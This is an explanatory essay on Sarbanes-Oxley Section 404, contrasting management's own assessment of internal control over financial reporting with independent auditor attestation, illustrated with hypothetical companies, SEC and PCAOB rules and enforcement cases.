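# Management's Own Assessment Versus Independent Auditor Attestation of Internal Control

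## Internal control and the two reports required by Section 404

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a United States law, provides for two annual reports on a public company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), meaning the reconciliations, approvals, access limits and similar procedures that the company uses to make its financial statements reliable. In the management report, the company's executives state whether its ICFR is effective. In the auditor attestation, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the same matter after running its own tests. Almost every public company must file a management report, but most are exempt from the auditor attestation. Investors in these exempt companies have only management's own assessment of ICFR.

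### How a control fails

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, explains in *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* that internal controls are procedures meant to give reasonable assurance that people in a company follow its policies. The guide draws on a framework, written by a committee known as COSO, that sorts controls by whether they affect operations, legal compliance or financial reporting. Section 404 covers only the controls that affect financial reporting.

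A wholesaler of plumbing parts might have a single bookkeeper who both enters suppliers' invoices in the ledger and approves the payments. Without anyone else's approval, she could invent a supplier, enter its invoice for $400,000 of valves and send the money to her own account. The ledger would then list valves that never arrived and overstate the company's assets by $400,000. An honest mistake could do similar damage if she typed $90,000 for a $9,000 invoice and nobody else checked the entry.

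The usual solution is to split the job. The bookkeeper enters the invoices, and a manager approves each payment after comparing it with the purchase order and the delivery note. This is a preventive control, because it catches a false entry before the company pays it. The company might add a detective control, which catches false entries after payment. For example, somebody other than the bookkeeper could compare the bank statement with the ledger each month and ask about any unfamiliar payment.

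If the wholesaler publishes accounts that include the imaginary valves, those accounts contain a misstatement, which is an error or fraud in published accounts. If the company later discovers the misstatement and corrects the accounts, the correction is a restatement. A count of restatements therefore includes only the misstatements that somebody found.

Under *AS 2201* (2007), the PCAOB's auditing standard for the attestation, a deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The wholesaler's original arrangement is deficient in design because it lacks a control it needs, the manager's approval. If the company adds that approval but the manager signs a stack of payments every Friday without opening the delivery notes, the design is sound but the control is deficient in operation.

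Many deficiencies are harmless. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. "Material" roughly means large or important enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. Whether the bookkeeper's double role is a material weakness therefore depends on how much money she handles and what else would catch a false entry. If she pays only for office supplies, about $30,000 a year at a company that earns $20 million, her entries are unlikely to mislead an investor. If she pays every supplier and nobody else reads the bank statement, the company has a material weakness because a large false entry could remain in the annual accounts.

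A material weakness can exist even when everyone involved is honest. The PCAOB notes that one can also exist when the accounts contain no material misstatement, because the test is whether a material misstatement could get through. One material weakness is enough to make internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) ineffective, however good the company's other controls are.

Effective ICFR provides only reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. The PCAOB's definition includes a warning that people can defeat a well-designed control. The bookkeeper and the manager might conspire, or the chief executive might order both of them to record a sale that never happened.

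### Why Congress acted

Congress turned to internal control after a run of accounting failures that began in 2001. Enron, an energy trader, had kept debts off its balance sheet by using entities it had set up for the purpose. WorldCom, a telephone company, had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, reports in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) that such failures led to restatements and bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees. The Act became law on July 30, 2002. It made executives more responsible for the accounts, tightened the rules on auditors' independence and created the PCAOB.

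### The management report

Section 404(a) of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. federal agency that regulates the securities markets, to write rules requiring every annual report to contain an internal control report. Management must use this report to accept responsibility for setting up adequate controls over financial reporting and keeping them working, and to assess how effective these were at the end of the company's latest fiscal year. The SEC adopted the resulting rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, in 2003. The rule does not apply to registered investment companies, such as mutual funds, because Congress exempted them from Section 404.

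*Management's Annual Report on ICFR*, from Corporate Compliance Insights, lists what the SEC's rules require the report to contain. Management must accept responsibility for ICFR, name the framework it used for its evaluation, state whether ICFR is effective and disclose any material weakness it has identified. It may not call ICFR effective if even one material weakness exists. If an auditor attestation accompanies the accounts, management must mention that too. The regulation that FindLaw reproduces as *Internal control over financial reporting* also requires the company to keep documents that give reasonable support for the assessment, though nobody outside the company has to read them.

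The management report appears in the company's annual filing with the SEC (Form 10-K for an American company and Form 20-F for most foreign ones). A newly public company can generally leave the report out of its first Form 10-K if it tells readers it has done so, as Deloitte explains in *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*.

Management's assessment covers only the year-end date. If the wholesaler splits the bookkeeper's job in August and the new approval works through the autumn, management can truthfully report effective ICFR at December 31, even though anyone could have slipped a false invoice through in the spring.

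Section 302 of the Act, rather than Section 404(a), requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a personal certification with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they are responsible for internal controls and have evaluated them. They also certify that they have told the company's auditors and the audit committee of its board about any material weakness, and about any fraud, large or small, by employees with a significant role in the controls. These duties also apply at exempt companies, so an executive there who hides a known weakness is breaking the law, but the violation has to be discovered before the law can be enforced.

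### The auditor attestation

Under Section 404(b), the accounting firm that audits a company's financial statements must also "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management". The attestation may not be a separate engagement, so the company cannot hire one firm for its accounts and another for its controls. The firm does both jobs in one integrated audit and may publish its two opinions in a single report. Since 2007, auditors have in practice given their own opinion directly on the controls, although the wording of the statute suggests that they evaluate management's assessment.

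The auditor's report goes into the same annual filing as management's. The audit firm addresses it to the shareholders and the board of directors and signs it in the firm's name. If the auditor finds a material weakness, the PCAOB standard requires an adverse opinion unless the company has restricted the auditor's work. If management has left that weakness out of its own report, the auditor must say so and describe the weakness and its actual and possible effects on the accounts. The annual filing of a company with an attestation is therefore supposed to disclose a disagreement between management and the auditor over a material weakness.

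The PCAOB is a private nonprofit organization that answers to the SEC, which approves its rules, standards and budget. It registers, inspects and disciplines the accounting firms that audit public companies, and sets the standards for their work. It has no such authority over a company's executives. Management's report falls under the SEC, which writes the rules for it, can bring enforcement cases and, under Section 408 of the Act, must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years.

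### The audit that every public company still has

A company exempt from the attestation must still hire an independent auditor to examine its financial statements, and that auditor must take controls into account. The exemption is often mistaken for an exemption from auditing, but it changes only what the auditor has to test and what the public can read afterwards.

In a financial statement audit, the auditor wants to know whether the numbers are right. At the wholesaler, the auditor might count the valves in the warehouse, ask suppliers to confirm what the company owes them and trace a sample of payments back to delivery notes. Auditors call such checks substantive procedures. They also assess control risk, the chance that the company's controls would let a misstatement through. An auditor who wants to rely on the manager's approval of payments, and so count fewer valves, must first test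 that the approval worked throughout the period. But the PCAOB expressly allows the auditor not to rely on the approval, and instead to assume it would catch no misstatements and count more valves.

To give an attestation opinion on ICFR as a whole, the auditor must gather evidence on controls over every part of the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible, including controls the auditor would ordinarily choose not to test when giving an opinion only on the financial statements. To test the approval of payments, for example, the auditor might draw a sample, find out who approved each payment, and check whether that person had the delivery note available and the authority to refuse.

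Suppose the auditor counts the valves and finds them all. The accounts are right, so the auditor gives them a clean opinion. But the bookkeeper still enters and approves every payment, and next year she may be less honest or more tired. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor cannot infer from correct accounts that a control is effective, and must test the control directly before calling it effective. The same annual report can therefore contain a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on ICFR.

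When the SEC widened the exemption, it pointed out that newly exempt companies would still have to maintain effective ICFR, that their top officers would still sign certifications, and that an independent auditor would still have to "consider ICFR" while auditing the accounts (SEC, 2020). Exempt companies therefore still face outside scrutiny, but the requirement to "consider" ICFR is weak. An auditor may consider a control, decide not to rely on it and never test whether it works, and the auditor's report on the accounts will contain no opinion on the control. Investors can tell whether a company's annual report includes an attestation because the SEC added a box to the cover that shows this.

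### Who is exempt, and what is at stake

Exemption depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. If a company has 10 million shares priced at $20 and its founder owns 6 million of them, the company is worth $200 million but its public float is $80 million. Companies with a small public float are exempt, as are somewhat larger ones with little revenue and, for up to five years, many newly public ones. The SEC calls companies below its size limits non-accelerated filers. It estimates, according to Mondaq, that they make up 64.6% of public companies and would make up 80.8% under a rule it proposed in May 2026, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*.

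When management alone reports, investors lose the assurance of an independent check, because no outsider has to test an exempt company's controls and publish the result. Identifying a material weakness takes a good deal of judgment. Management must decide, for example, whether a large false entry is reasonably possible or merely conceivable, and whether the owner's monthly glance at the bank statement would catch it. The people making these judgments built the controls and would have to announce the failure. They may overlook a weakness, or see it and class it as a lesser deficiency, which the management report need not mention. On the other hand, the executives of a small company may know its procedures better than a visiting auditor does, and the money for an attestation might be better spent on a second bookkeeper.

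The same question arises when AI developers state for themselves whether they have followed their safety frameworks. In these documents, developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply.

The question is hard to answer from company filings because a report of effective ICFR reads the same whether the controls are sound or nobody has noticed the fault. Restatements help, since a company that corrects a large error in last year's accounts probably had a weakness last year, even if its management reported none. But restatements don't reveal a weakness that caused no error, as at the wholesaler with the honest bookkeeper, or one that caused an error nobody found, as at the wholesaler where nobody counts the missing valves.

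## How management assesses its own controls

Congress did not prescribe a method for management's yearly assessment of ICFR. When companies began to comply in 2004, the most complete instructions available were in the PCAOB's standard for outside auditors, and companies later told the SEC they had felt compelled to follow it. They also complained about the cost. In a 2008 release, the SEC noted claims that the burden was disproportionately high for smaller companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had proposed separate guidance for managers to make their evaluations "more efficient and cost-effective", Investment Executive reported at the time.

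The final version, the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management’s Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), took effect that June. It is based on two principles. Management should first decide whether the company has controls that adequately address the risk of a material misstatement, then gather more evidence about the controls where that risk is high and less where it is low. The SEC deliberately supplied no checklist, but in practice management identifies the risks, picks the controls that address them, decides how much evidence each control needs, gathers that evidence, evaluates any deficiencies and reports.

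The SEC's companion rule, *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), gave the guidance legal weight by making an evaluation that follows it "one way" to satisfy the annual duty to evaluate ICFR. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. Most safe harbours set precise conditions that a company can prove it has met, but the SEC acknowledged that this one was different. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked the SEC to accept any evaluation that identified the risks, checked that controls addressed them and gathered evidence in proportion to risk. The agency declined because even a short list might narrow the range of acceptable methods. Whether an evaluation was sufficient would still depend on the company's circumstances. The safe harbour therefore protects a company's choice of this method, but offers less protection if the company applied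 it carelessly.

A hypothetical company makes laboratory freezers, sells about $40 million of them a year and is exempt from the auditor attestation. Its finance team has five honest, competent people: a chief financial officer, a controller who runs the daily accounts, an accountant who bills customers, another who pays suppliers, and a payroll clerk. An error of $200,000 would be material.

### Choosing the risks and the controls

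Management starts by asking what the SEC calls "what could go wrong" in each part of the accounts. It considers fraud as well as error, since the SEC expects some risk of fraud at every company. A large business may need specialists from several departments to identify these risks. In a small, centralized company with simple processes, the SEC accepts that managers may know enough from their daily involvement to do so.

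The freezer maker's chief financial officer and controller spend an afternoon listing the risks that staff might bill customers before the freezers ship, that somebody might pay a false supplier, and that old models in the warehouse might be worth less than the accounts show. The two miss the risk from returns. In the spring the head of sales began letting distributors return freezers they couldn't sell, and he didn't think to tell the finance team. The company may therefore be recording revenue it will have to give back. No control covers these returns, and the rest of the evaluation is unlikely to expose the gap because every later step works from the list.

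Next, management matches each risk with a control. It need not examine every control the company has. If two controls each address a risk adequately, it may pick the one that is easier to check. It may also rely on an entity-level control, one that operates across the whole company, such as a senior manager's review of the monthly results. If that review is precise enough to catch a material misstatement, management need not evaluate other controls for that risk.

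To guard against early billing, the freezer maker could rely on the billing accountant, who matches invoices with shipping records, or on the chief financial officer, who compares each month's sales with the budget. It chooses the monthly comparison, which the chief financial officer already does. But sales average $3.3 million a month and often swing by $300,000, so $200,000 of premature invoices would look like normal variation. She has caught larger errors this way and sincerely believes she would catch this one.

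### Deciding how much evidence is enough

For each control, management then judges how likely the related item in the accounts is to be materially wrong and how likely the control is to fail. An item is riskier if it is large, rests on estimates, involves complicated accounting or is vulnerable to fraud. A control is riskier if it is complex, depends on someone's judgement, has recently been taken over by someone new or could be overridden by an executive. The higher the combined risk, the more evidence management needs, and the better that evidence should be.

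Some companies asked the SEC to let them examine low-risk controls in rotation, perhaps once every three years. The SEC refused, so management needs some evidence every year about every control it relies on. Good results in earlier years can still lower a control's risk rating and so reduce the amount of evidence required.

Management can get the evidence from direct tests, in which someone with little stake in the result periodically checks whether the control worked, or from monitoring, the routine checks that managers and staff make during their work. Monitoring includes self-assessment, even by the person who operates the control. The SEC acknowledges that this person is less objective and generally provides weaker evidence, but management may rely on monitoring without direct tests where the risk is low. The SEC ordinarily expects direct tests or monitoring by someone more objective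 where the risk is high.

Smaller companies have a further option, which the SEC calls "daily interaction". If the managers who assess ICFR also supervise the controls directly, what they see in the course of their work may be sufficient evidence. This suits a company with centralized operations and few people, but generally not one with several layers of management, where the people at the top don't see the controls at work. Several accounting firms questioned whether daily interaction was sufficient or asked how a manager could demonstrate that it was. The SEC adopted the passage substantially as proposed.

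At the freezer maker, management rates supplier payments as low risk because they are routine and have caused no trouble for years. Its evidence is a form on which the accountant who pays suppliers confirms that the controller approves each new supplier. She ticks "yes" in good faith because she has always asked him. But since the company changed its accounting software in August, she has been able to add a supplier and pay it without his approval. She doesn't know this because she has never tried. A tester who looked up her access rights would have found the problem in a few minutes.

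The value of the old freezers is high-risk because the controller has to estimate it. Management should want evidence from somebody independent of him, but the two accountants and the clerk all report to him. That leaves the chief financial officer, who relies on her daily interaction with him. Every quarter she sees him review the list of old models and discusses it with him, so she knows he does the review conscientiously. But neither of them knows that the warehouse system resets a freezer's age whenever someone moves it to another shelf.

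Management's supporting documents must cover the design of the controls and how it evaluated them, but the company can largely choose their form. When managers' evidence comes from their daily interaction with the controls, the SEC accepts that a small company may have created few documents specifically for the evaluation, and that memos and e-mails may show how the managers monitored the controls. The freezer maker's file holds the list of risks, the supplier accountant's form and a short memo about the quarterly stock review. These papers accurately record what everyone did, but nothing in them would alert a reader to the faults.

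### Judging deficiencies and writing the report

In January the billing accountant mentions that she invoiced five freezers, together worth $45,000, before they left the warehouse in December. The controller corrects the accounts. Management must now judge how large an error the faulty control could have let through, not just the $45,000 error that occurred. It must combine deficiencies that affect the same part of the accounts. It may also consider a compensating control, meaning another control that would have caught the mistake, if that control is precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

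The SEC lists four signs that should make management consider whether the company has a material weakness: fraud by senior management, a restatement to correct a material misstatement, a material misstatement in the current accounts that the company's controls would have missed, and poor oversight by the audit committee. The SEC originally proposed calling these "strong indicators" but dropped the word "strong" to leave more room for judgement. Even a restatement does not require management to conclude that a material weakness exists.

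None of the four applies at the freezer maker. The controller reasons that the chief financial officer's monthly comparison would have revealed anything close to $200,000, so he classes the early billing as a lesser deficiency. He is relying on that comparison as a compensating control, even though it was too coarse to serve as the main control. If the deficiency is significant, he must tell the audit committee and the auditor, but he does not have to tell investors.

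In its report, management may not call ICFR "effective except for" a particular weakness. It also may not exclude a process that it could not examine, such as payroll work at an outside firm that refuses access. It must decide whether its inability to examine the process is serious enough to make ICFR ineffective.

The freezer maker reports that its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is effective, but it has no control for distributors' returns, and its controls over billing, supplier payments and old stock are unreliable. Any of these faults might be a material weakness, depending on the sums involved, but management has considered the severity of only one. If the company later restates its accounts, the SEC does not require management to revise its original conclusion, though management must consider whether what it told investors has become misleading.

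### What an auditor would need

An auditor giving an attestation could not base an opinion on the supplier accountant's form or on the chief financial officer's familiarity with the controller. The auditor would need independent evidence, such as a check of who can approve a new supplier in the software and a comparison of some freezers' recorded ages with their production dates. Those checks would probably expose two of the faults, but the auditor might still miss the returns if the head of sales had agreed to them by telephone.

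The SEC justifies the difference by the two parties' roles. Managers work with the controls every day, so they start with knowledge that an auditor lacks, while the auditor has to be independent and sceptical. Some companies wanted auditors to focus on reviewing management's process and do much less testing themselves. The SEC rejected this because such a review might not give an auditor enough assurance to say whether management's conclusion was correct.

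### Proportionate or too lenient?

The SEC argued for flexibility partly because of cost. If a five-person team had to test every control the way an outsider would, it might have to hire consultants, and would spend much of the money confirming what it already knew. The SEC also argued that detailed instructions could make evaluations worse, because managers would focus on the instructions instead of the risks in their own business. It therefore turned down requests for sample sizes and worked examples, but insisted that small companies could not be less rigorous.

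Critics, including the Consumer Federation of America and the credit-rating agency Moody's, warned that companies would use the flexibility to perform inadequate evaluations. They also observed that companies too often disclosed a material weakness only when they restated their accounts, which was too late to warn anyone. In response, the SEC predicted that concentrating on the highest risks would bring earlier disclosure. According to Posner (2008), in *SEC posts presentation regarding Staff Review of Common Financial Reporting Issues*, SEC staff were still urging companies in December 2008 to look for weaknesses before an error revealed them.

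Even without abuse, the freezer maker could miss a faulty control, because management's own view of the risk determines how thoroughly it tests. If management wrongly rates a control as safe, it also skips the test that would have corrected the rating. Daily contact with a control is good evidence that people are carrying it out, but much weaker evidence that it would catch an error. Flexibility makes sense for a company of this size, but it also lets management use very little evidence to conclude that its controls are effective.

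### Missing and empty assessments

Some small companies did not complete an evaluation at all. SEC staff reviewed the disclosures of non-accelerated filers that had to assess ICFR for the first time in 2007, and the Center for Audit Quality's *SEC’s Findings of Section 404(a) Deficiencies for First Time Filers* (2008) reported the results to audit firms. Some companies had started an assessment but run out of time or money. Many did not say whether they had done one. Others wrongly believed that the requirement did not apply to them, or reported an evaluation but left out its conclusion.

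The SEC's staff treat an annual report without the management report as materially deficient. The company temporarily loses the use of Form S-8, which registers shares for employees, and its shareholders lose Rule 144, which many of them need to resell unregistered shares. The Center for Audit Quality explains that the company can restore both by filing the missing report, whether management concludes that ICFR is effective or ineffective. But because the report was late, the company still cannot file a new Form S-3, a short form for selling securities to the public. These penalties give a company a strong reason to state a conclusion, but they don't depend on how well management supported it.

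Fines for failing to complete the evaluation have been modest. In January 2019 the SEC (2019) announced settlements with Grupo Simec, a Mexican steelmaker, and Lifeway Foods, an American dairy company, each of which had failed to complete its evaluation two years running. Grupo Simec paid $200,000 and had to hire an independent consultant, while Lifeway paid $100,000. The fines were also for failing to fix material weaknesses they had disclosed year after year. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

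The SEC has also brought cases over evaluations that it alleged management had not properly carried out. QSGI's management report for 2008 stated that the company's chief executive, Marc Sherman, had taken part in assessing ICFR. The SEC alleged that he had not, and charged him and the former chief financial officer. A settled action in the case was unusual because it rested only on false statements about controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Financial Reporting and the Law* (2014). Earlier charges over ICFR had come with allegations of false accounts or foreign bribery. The oil company Magnum Hunter Resources and several individuals later settled charges that included deficient evaluation of the company's ICFR, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Settles Charges With Texas Company for Faulty Evaluations of Internal Controls* (2016).

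An inadequate assessment can go unnoticed for years, as a more recent case shows. *Trio of SEC Enforcement Actions Underscores Importance of Internal Controls* (Solomon, Bednar and Duncan, 2024) describes how National Energy Services Reunited, an oilfield services company, bought two businesses in 2018 and relied on their accounting practices without properly assessing them. It discovered the resulting errors only in March 2022 and then had to restate three years of accounts. It settled with the SEC for $400,000 and agreed to pay another $1.2 million if it did not fix its controls in time.

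## Attesting to management's assessment and giving a direct opinion on controls

Suppose the freezer maker obtains an auditor attestation even though it is exempt. Its auditor could vouch that management followed a sound process when it assessed ICFR, that management reached the correct conclusion, or that the controls are effective.

A good assessment process, a correct conclusion and effective controls can each exist without the others. A company's managers might list the risks carefully, test the right controls and still wrongly report that ICFR is effective, because nobody knew that the warehouse system was resetting the age of old stock. At another company, the chief executive might sign the report without looking at anything and still be right, because a diligent controller had kept the controls in order. Managers who find a material weakness and report it accurately have a good process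 and a correct conclusion, but their company's controls are not effective.

### What the Act asks for

Section 404(b) requires the auditor to attest to management's "assessment", which can mean either the work of assessing or the resulting conclusion. Section 103 of the same Act is less ambiguous. It says the PCAOB's standard for these audits must require the auditor to test the company's controls, evaluate whether they give reasonable assurance that the company records its transactions properly, and describe any material weaknesses.

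In October 2003 the PCAOB proposed that auditors examine both management's process and the controls, then give an opinion on whether management's conclusion was correct. Almost all the investors and auditors who commented supported this, but many companies did not. They argued that Congress had asked for less and that auditors would be repeating management's work at the company's expense. Some wanted the auditor to evaluate only management's process and the tests that management and its internal auditors had done. Others accepted that the auditor would have to test some controls directly, but wanted far fewer tests.

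The PCAOB kept its approach in the final version of *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which the SEC approved in June 2004, and explained why in an appendix. It reasoned that an auditor who only reviewed management's work could not be sure enough that management was right. It also thought that investors who saw an auditor's report beside a statement that ICFR was effective would reasonably assume that the auditor had tested the controls. The PCAOB expected companies to spend more on maintaining and assessing their own controls than on the auditor.

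Banking provided a precedent. Since 1993, large federally insured banks had needed a similar pair of reports from management and an auditor. A bank's auditor could give an opinion either on management's statement or directly on the controls, because both required the same amount of work. An auditor cannot confirm management's statement without finding out whether the controls work.

### Two opinions

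The 2003 proposal had given auditors a similar choice of wording unless they found a material weakness, in which case they had to give an opinion directly on the controls. The PCAOB worried that a reader might misunderstand an auditor who agreed with management that ICFR was ineffective. Some commenters thought that changing the form of the opinion in those cases would itself confuse people. Others believed the Act called for both opinions, one under Section 404 and one under Section 103. The PCAOB decided to require both in every report.

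The table shows what the auditor would write in each case, assuming the auditor has judged the controls correctly and management has fairly described any weakness it reports. A clean opinion is favourable and an adverse opinion is unfavourable.

| Controls | Management's report | Opinion on the assessment (2004 standard) | Opinion on the controls (2004 standard) | Single opinion on the controls (2007 standard) |
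|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Not effective | Not effective | Clean | Adverse | Adverse |
| Not effective | Effective | Adverse | Adverse | Adverse, with a description of the weakness that management left out |
| Effective | Not effective | Adverse | Clean | Clean, with an explanation of what is wrong with management's report |

The last row follows from the logic of the opinions, but none of the seven model reports that accompanied the 2004 standard covers it. Such a dispute would be unusual, since management has little reason to insist that a material weakness exists when its auditor disagrees.

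The two opinions are most awkward to read together when management correctly reports that ICFR is ineffective. In one of the model reports in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, the auditor of an imaginary W Company writes that management's assessment that the company did not maintain effective ICFR "is fairly stated, in all material respects". In the next paragraph, the auditor writes that the company "has not maintained effective internal control over financial reporting" because of a material weakness.

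Both statements are true. The clean opinion means that the managers' assessment was truthful, while the adverse opinion means that a material misstatement could get into the accounts. An investor deciding whether to trust the company's next figures needs to know about that risk, and could miss it by stopping reading at "fairly stated".

The table has no column for whether management's process was sound, because that depends on how management reached its conclusion, and the table shows only the conclusion. The 2004 standard required the auditor to evaluate the process, but neither of the auditor's opinions was about it.

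### One opinion

After three years, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007, now AS 2201) replaced the two-opinion report with a single opinion on whether the controls are effective. By then the PCAOB had concluded that these audits cost more than expected and that auditors sometimes did more work than necessary. It dropped the opinion on management's assessment because it considered it redundant and thought it confused people about the scope of the auditor's work.

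The table supports the claim of redundancy. Anyone who has management's report and the auditor's opinion on the controls can work out the opinion on the assessment, which is clean if the two agree and adverse if they don't. Readers can also work out the state of the controls from management's report and the opinion on the assessment, since a clean opinion on a report of ineffective ICFR means that the controls are ineffective. But this requires combining two documents, whereas a direct opinion makes sense by itself.

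In a separate change, the PCAOB also removed the auditor's duty to evaluate management's process, to stop managers from treating the auditors' standard as their own instructions. People confused the two changes even at the time. Compliance Week reported that auditors would no longer have to give an opinion on "management's assessment process", although they had never given one. It also reported that Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, had explained the removal of the second opinion as a response to concerns that auditors were driving management's evaluations.

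Critics told the SEC that it and the PCAOB had kept the wrong opinion. They argued that Section 404(b) called for an opinion on management's assessment, and that a direct opinion on the controls created unnecessary and duplicate work. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) names several of these critics, including the Alamo Group, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Hundred Group of Finance Directors.

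The SEC disagreed. Like the PCAOB, it doubted that a review of management's work would give an auditor enough assurance. A single direct opinion also made clear to investors that the auditor was not judging management's process. The SEC feared that if auditors had to judge that process, managers might be less willing to design an evaluation that suited their company, and audit costs might rise without a matching benefit.

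The critics' reading of Section 404(b) is plausible if one reads that section alone, but Section 103 is hard to reconcile with an auditor who tests no controls. Their argument about cost depends on which opinion they wanted the auditor to give. An opinion that management's conclusion is correct requires the same tests as a direct opinion, so it would save almost nothing. An opinion on management's process could be much cheaper, because the auditor would only need to read the company's file. That auditor might object to the freezer maker's monthly sales comparison, but would find the supplier accountant's form in order and never learn that she could pay a new supplier without approval.

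### How the auditor reaches an opinion

The freezer maker's auditor has to decide whether a material weakness existed on December 31. Under AS 2201, the auditor uses the same control framework as management and the same materiality threshold as in the audit of the accounts, here $200,000.

The auditor starts by identifying which items in the accounts could be materially wrong, and how. When a company reports a figure for unsold freezers, for example, it is claiming that the freezers exist, that it owns them and that they are worth the stated amount. If a material misstatement is reasonably possible in any of these respects, the auditor needs evidence about a control that addresses it. The auditor must also evaluate the integrity of senior managers, the audit committee's oversight and the process for closing the books at year-end. The risk of fraud deserves particular attention, including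 the risk that an executive will override the controls.

Auditors usually perform a walkthrough to learn where errors could enter the accounts. They follow a transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them along the way. The freezer maker's auditor might follow the sale of one freezer from the distributor's order, through the warehouse and the invoice, to the ledger.

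The best questions go beyond the transaction the auditor is following. If the auditor asks what happens when a distributor sends a freezer back, the billing accountant, who doesn't know what the head of sales has promised, might reply that this hardly ever happens. But the auditor would at least learn that the company has no procedure for returns, and could then question the head of sales.

The 2004 standard required walkthroughs for every major class of transactions. The PCAOB came to suspect that some auditors performed them only to meet the requirement. Since 2007, auditors have had to achieve the purposes of a walkthrough but may use another method that works as well.

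Next, the auditor selects the controls to test, which need not be the ones management relied on. If two controls address the same risk, the auditor can test just one. The freezer maker's management relied on the monthly comparison of sales with the budget to catch early billing. The auditor would first test this control's design by asking whether it would catch a material error if a competent person carried it out as intended. It would not, because normal swings in sales could hide such an error. The auditor would therefore test the billing accountant's matching of invoices with shipping records instead, which is well designed.

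The auditor must then test whether the matching works in practice. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test, from the one that ordinarily provides the weakest evidence to the one that provides the strongest: asking staff about a control, watching them perform it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. The auditor might therefore take 40 invoices and compare each one with the shipping record. A single error would not necessarily make the control ineffective, but the five freezers that the company billed too early in December would count against it.

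Auditors may use tests done by internal auditors or other employees if those people are competent and objective, but the auditors must do more of the work themselves where the risk is higher. They may not use the work of someone with little objectivity, however competent, which rules out the supplier accountant's form about her own control.

The auditor must test the important controls every year. If a control worked last year and nothing has changed, a simpler test may be enough. Many companies wanted auditors to spread the tests over several years, as some had wanted for management's own evaluation. The PCAOB refused because the tests are the only basis for an opinion on controls, and an auditor has to test a control to know whether people are still carrying it out. Auditors must also vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable.

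After testing, the auditor judges how large an error each deficiency could let through, alone or combined with others. The freezer maker's controller had classed the early billing as a lesser deficiency by relying on the monthly comparison, which the auditor has already found too imprecise. Since all invoices pass through billing, the auditor might well conclude that a $200,000 error is reasonably possible, and so identify a material weakness where management found none.

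The auditor does not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. If the auditor finds any, they must tell management about them in writing and report the significant ones to the audit committee.

### The year-end date and reasonable assurance

The opinion applies only to December 31, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls had worked for a sufficient period before then. An auditor who tests the billing control in October must find out whether anything changed in the last months of the year. The controls over the annual closing of the books usually operate after December 31, so the auditor cannot test them until then.

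A company can correct a material weakness during the year and still receive a clean opinion if the new control has operated long enough for the auditor to test it. In one of the 2004 model reports, W Company replaces its faulty system for recording cash receipts on December 20. The auditor cannot gather enough evidence about the new system and gives a favourable opinion "except for" whatever further evidence might have revealed. The current standard does not allow this kind of opinion. If something restricts the scope of the audit, the auditor must either withdraw from the engagement or disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they cannot give one.

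In a clean opinion, the auditor states that the company maintained effective ICFR "in all material respects". The opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level but not a guarantee. The auditor must warn in the report that controls may fail to catch a misstatement and may deteriorate after year-end. The auditor may also have missed a material weakness.

### The integrated audit

Because the same firm audits the accounts and the controls, it can use one set of tests for both. If the freezer maker's billing control passed the test of 40 invoices, the result would support the opinion on ICFR and let the auditor check fewer individual sales.

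But the two audits cover different periods. For the opinion on ICFR, the auditor only needs evidence that the billing control worked for long enough before December 31. To rely on it for the whole year's revenue, the auditor needs evidence that it worked all year. If the company had repaired the control in September, the auditor could call it effective at year-end but might still need to check more of the spring's sales individually.

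Findings from each audit also affect the other. A deficient control may lead the auditor to check more of the numbers directly. A material misstatement that those checks uncover and the company's controls would have missed is a sign of a material weakness, even if the company corrects the figure before publishing its accounts. The auditor's work is not part of the company's ICFR, so management cannot cite the auditor's discovery of the error as evidence that the controls worked.

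Combining the audits may save little at a company like the freezer maker. However good the controls are, the auditor must still do some direct checking of every part of the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible. Because the company's finance team has only five people, the auditor might prefer to verify the numbers directly throughout, and would then test the controls mainly to give the opinion on ICFR.

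### Whether management's report is now redundant

If the auditor is right about the controls, investors learn little more from management's conclusion. Agreement between the two reports also does not show that management would have reached the same conclusion alone. The PCAOB requires the auditor to tell management and the audit committee in writing about every material weakness before issuing the auditor's report. Management can then change its report to match. The freezer maker's managers believed that ICFR was effective, but after receiving the auditor's letter about the billing control, they would probably report that it was not. Investors would see two matching reports and would not know that management had missed the weakness.

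Management's report is still useful for its details. If it fairly describes a material weakness, the auditor's report need only identify the weakness and refer to that description. The auditor also checks that management's report contains everything the SEC requires and must explain any omission.

Management's assessment matters more than its report. Before the 2007 change, the PCAOB required auditors to disclaim an opinion if management had not accepted responsibility for ICFR and evaluated it. Today management must give the auditor a letter stating that it has evaluated ICFR and disclosed every deficiency it found. If management refuses, the auditor must withdraw from the engagement or disclaim an opinion. The auditor therefore learns of deficiencies that management knows about but an outsider might miss.

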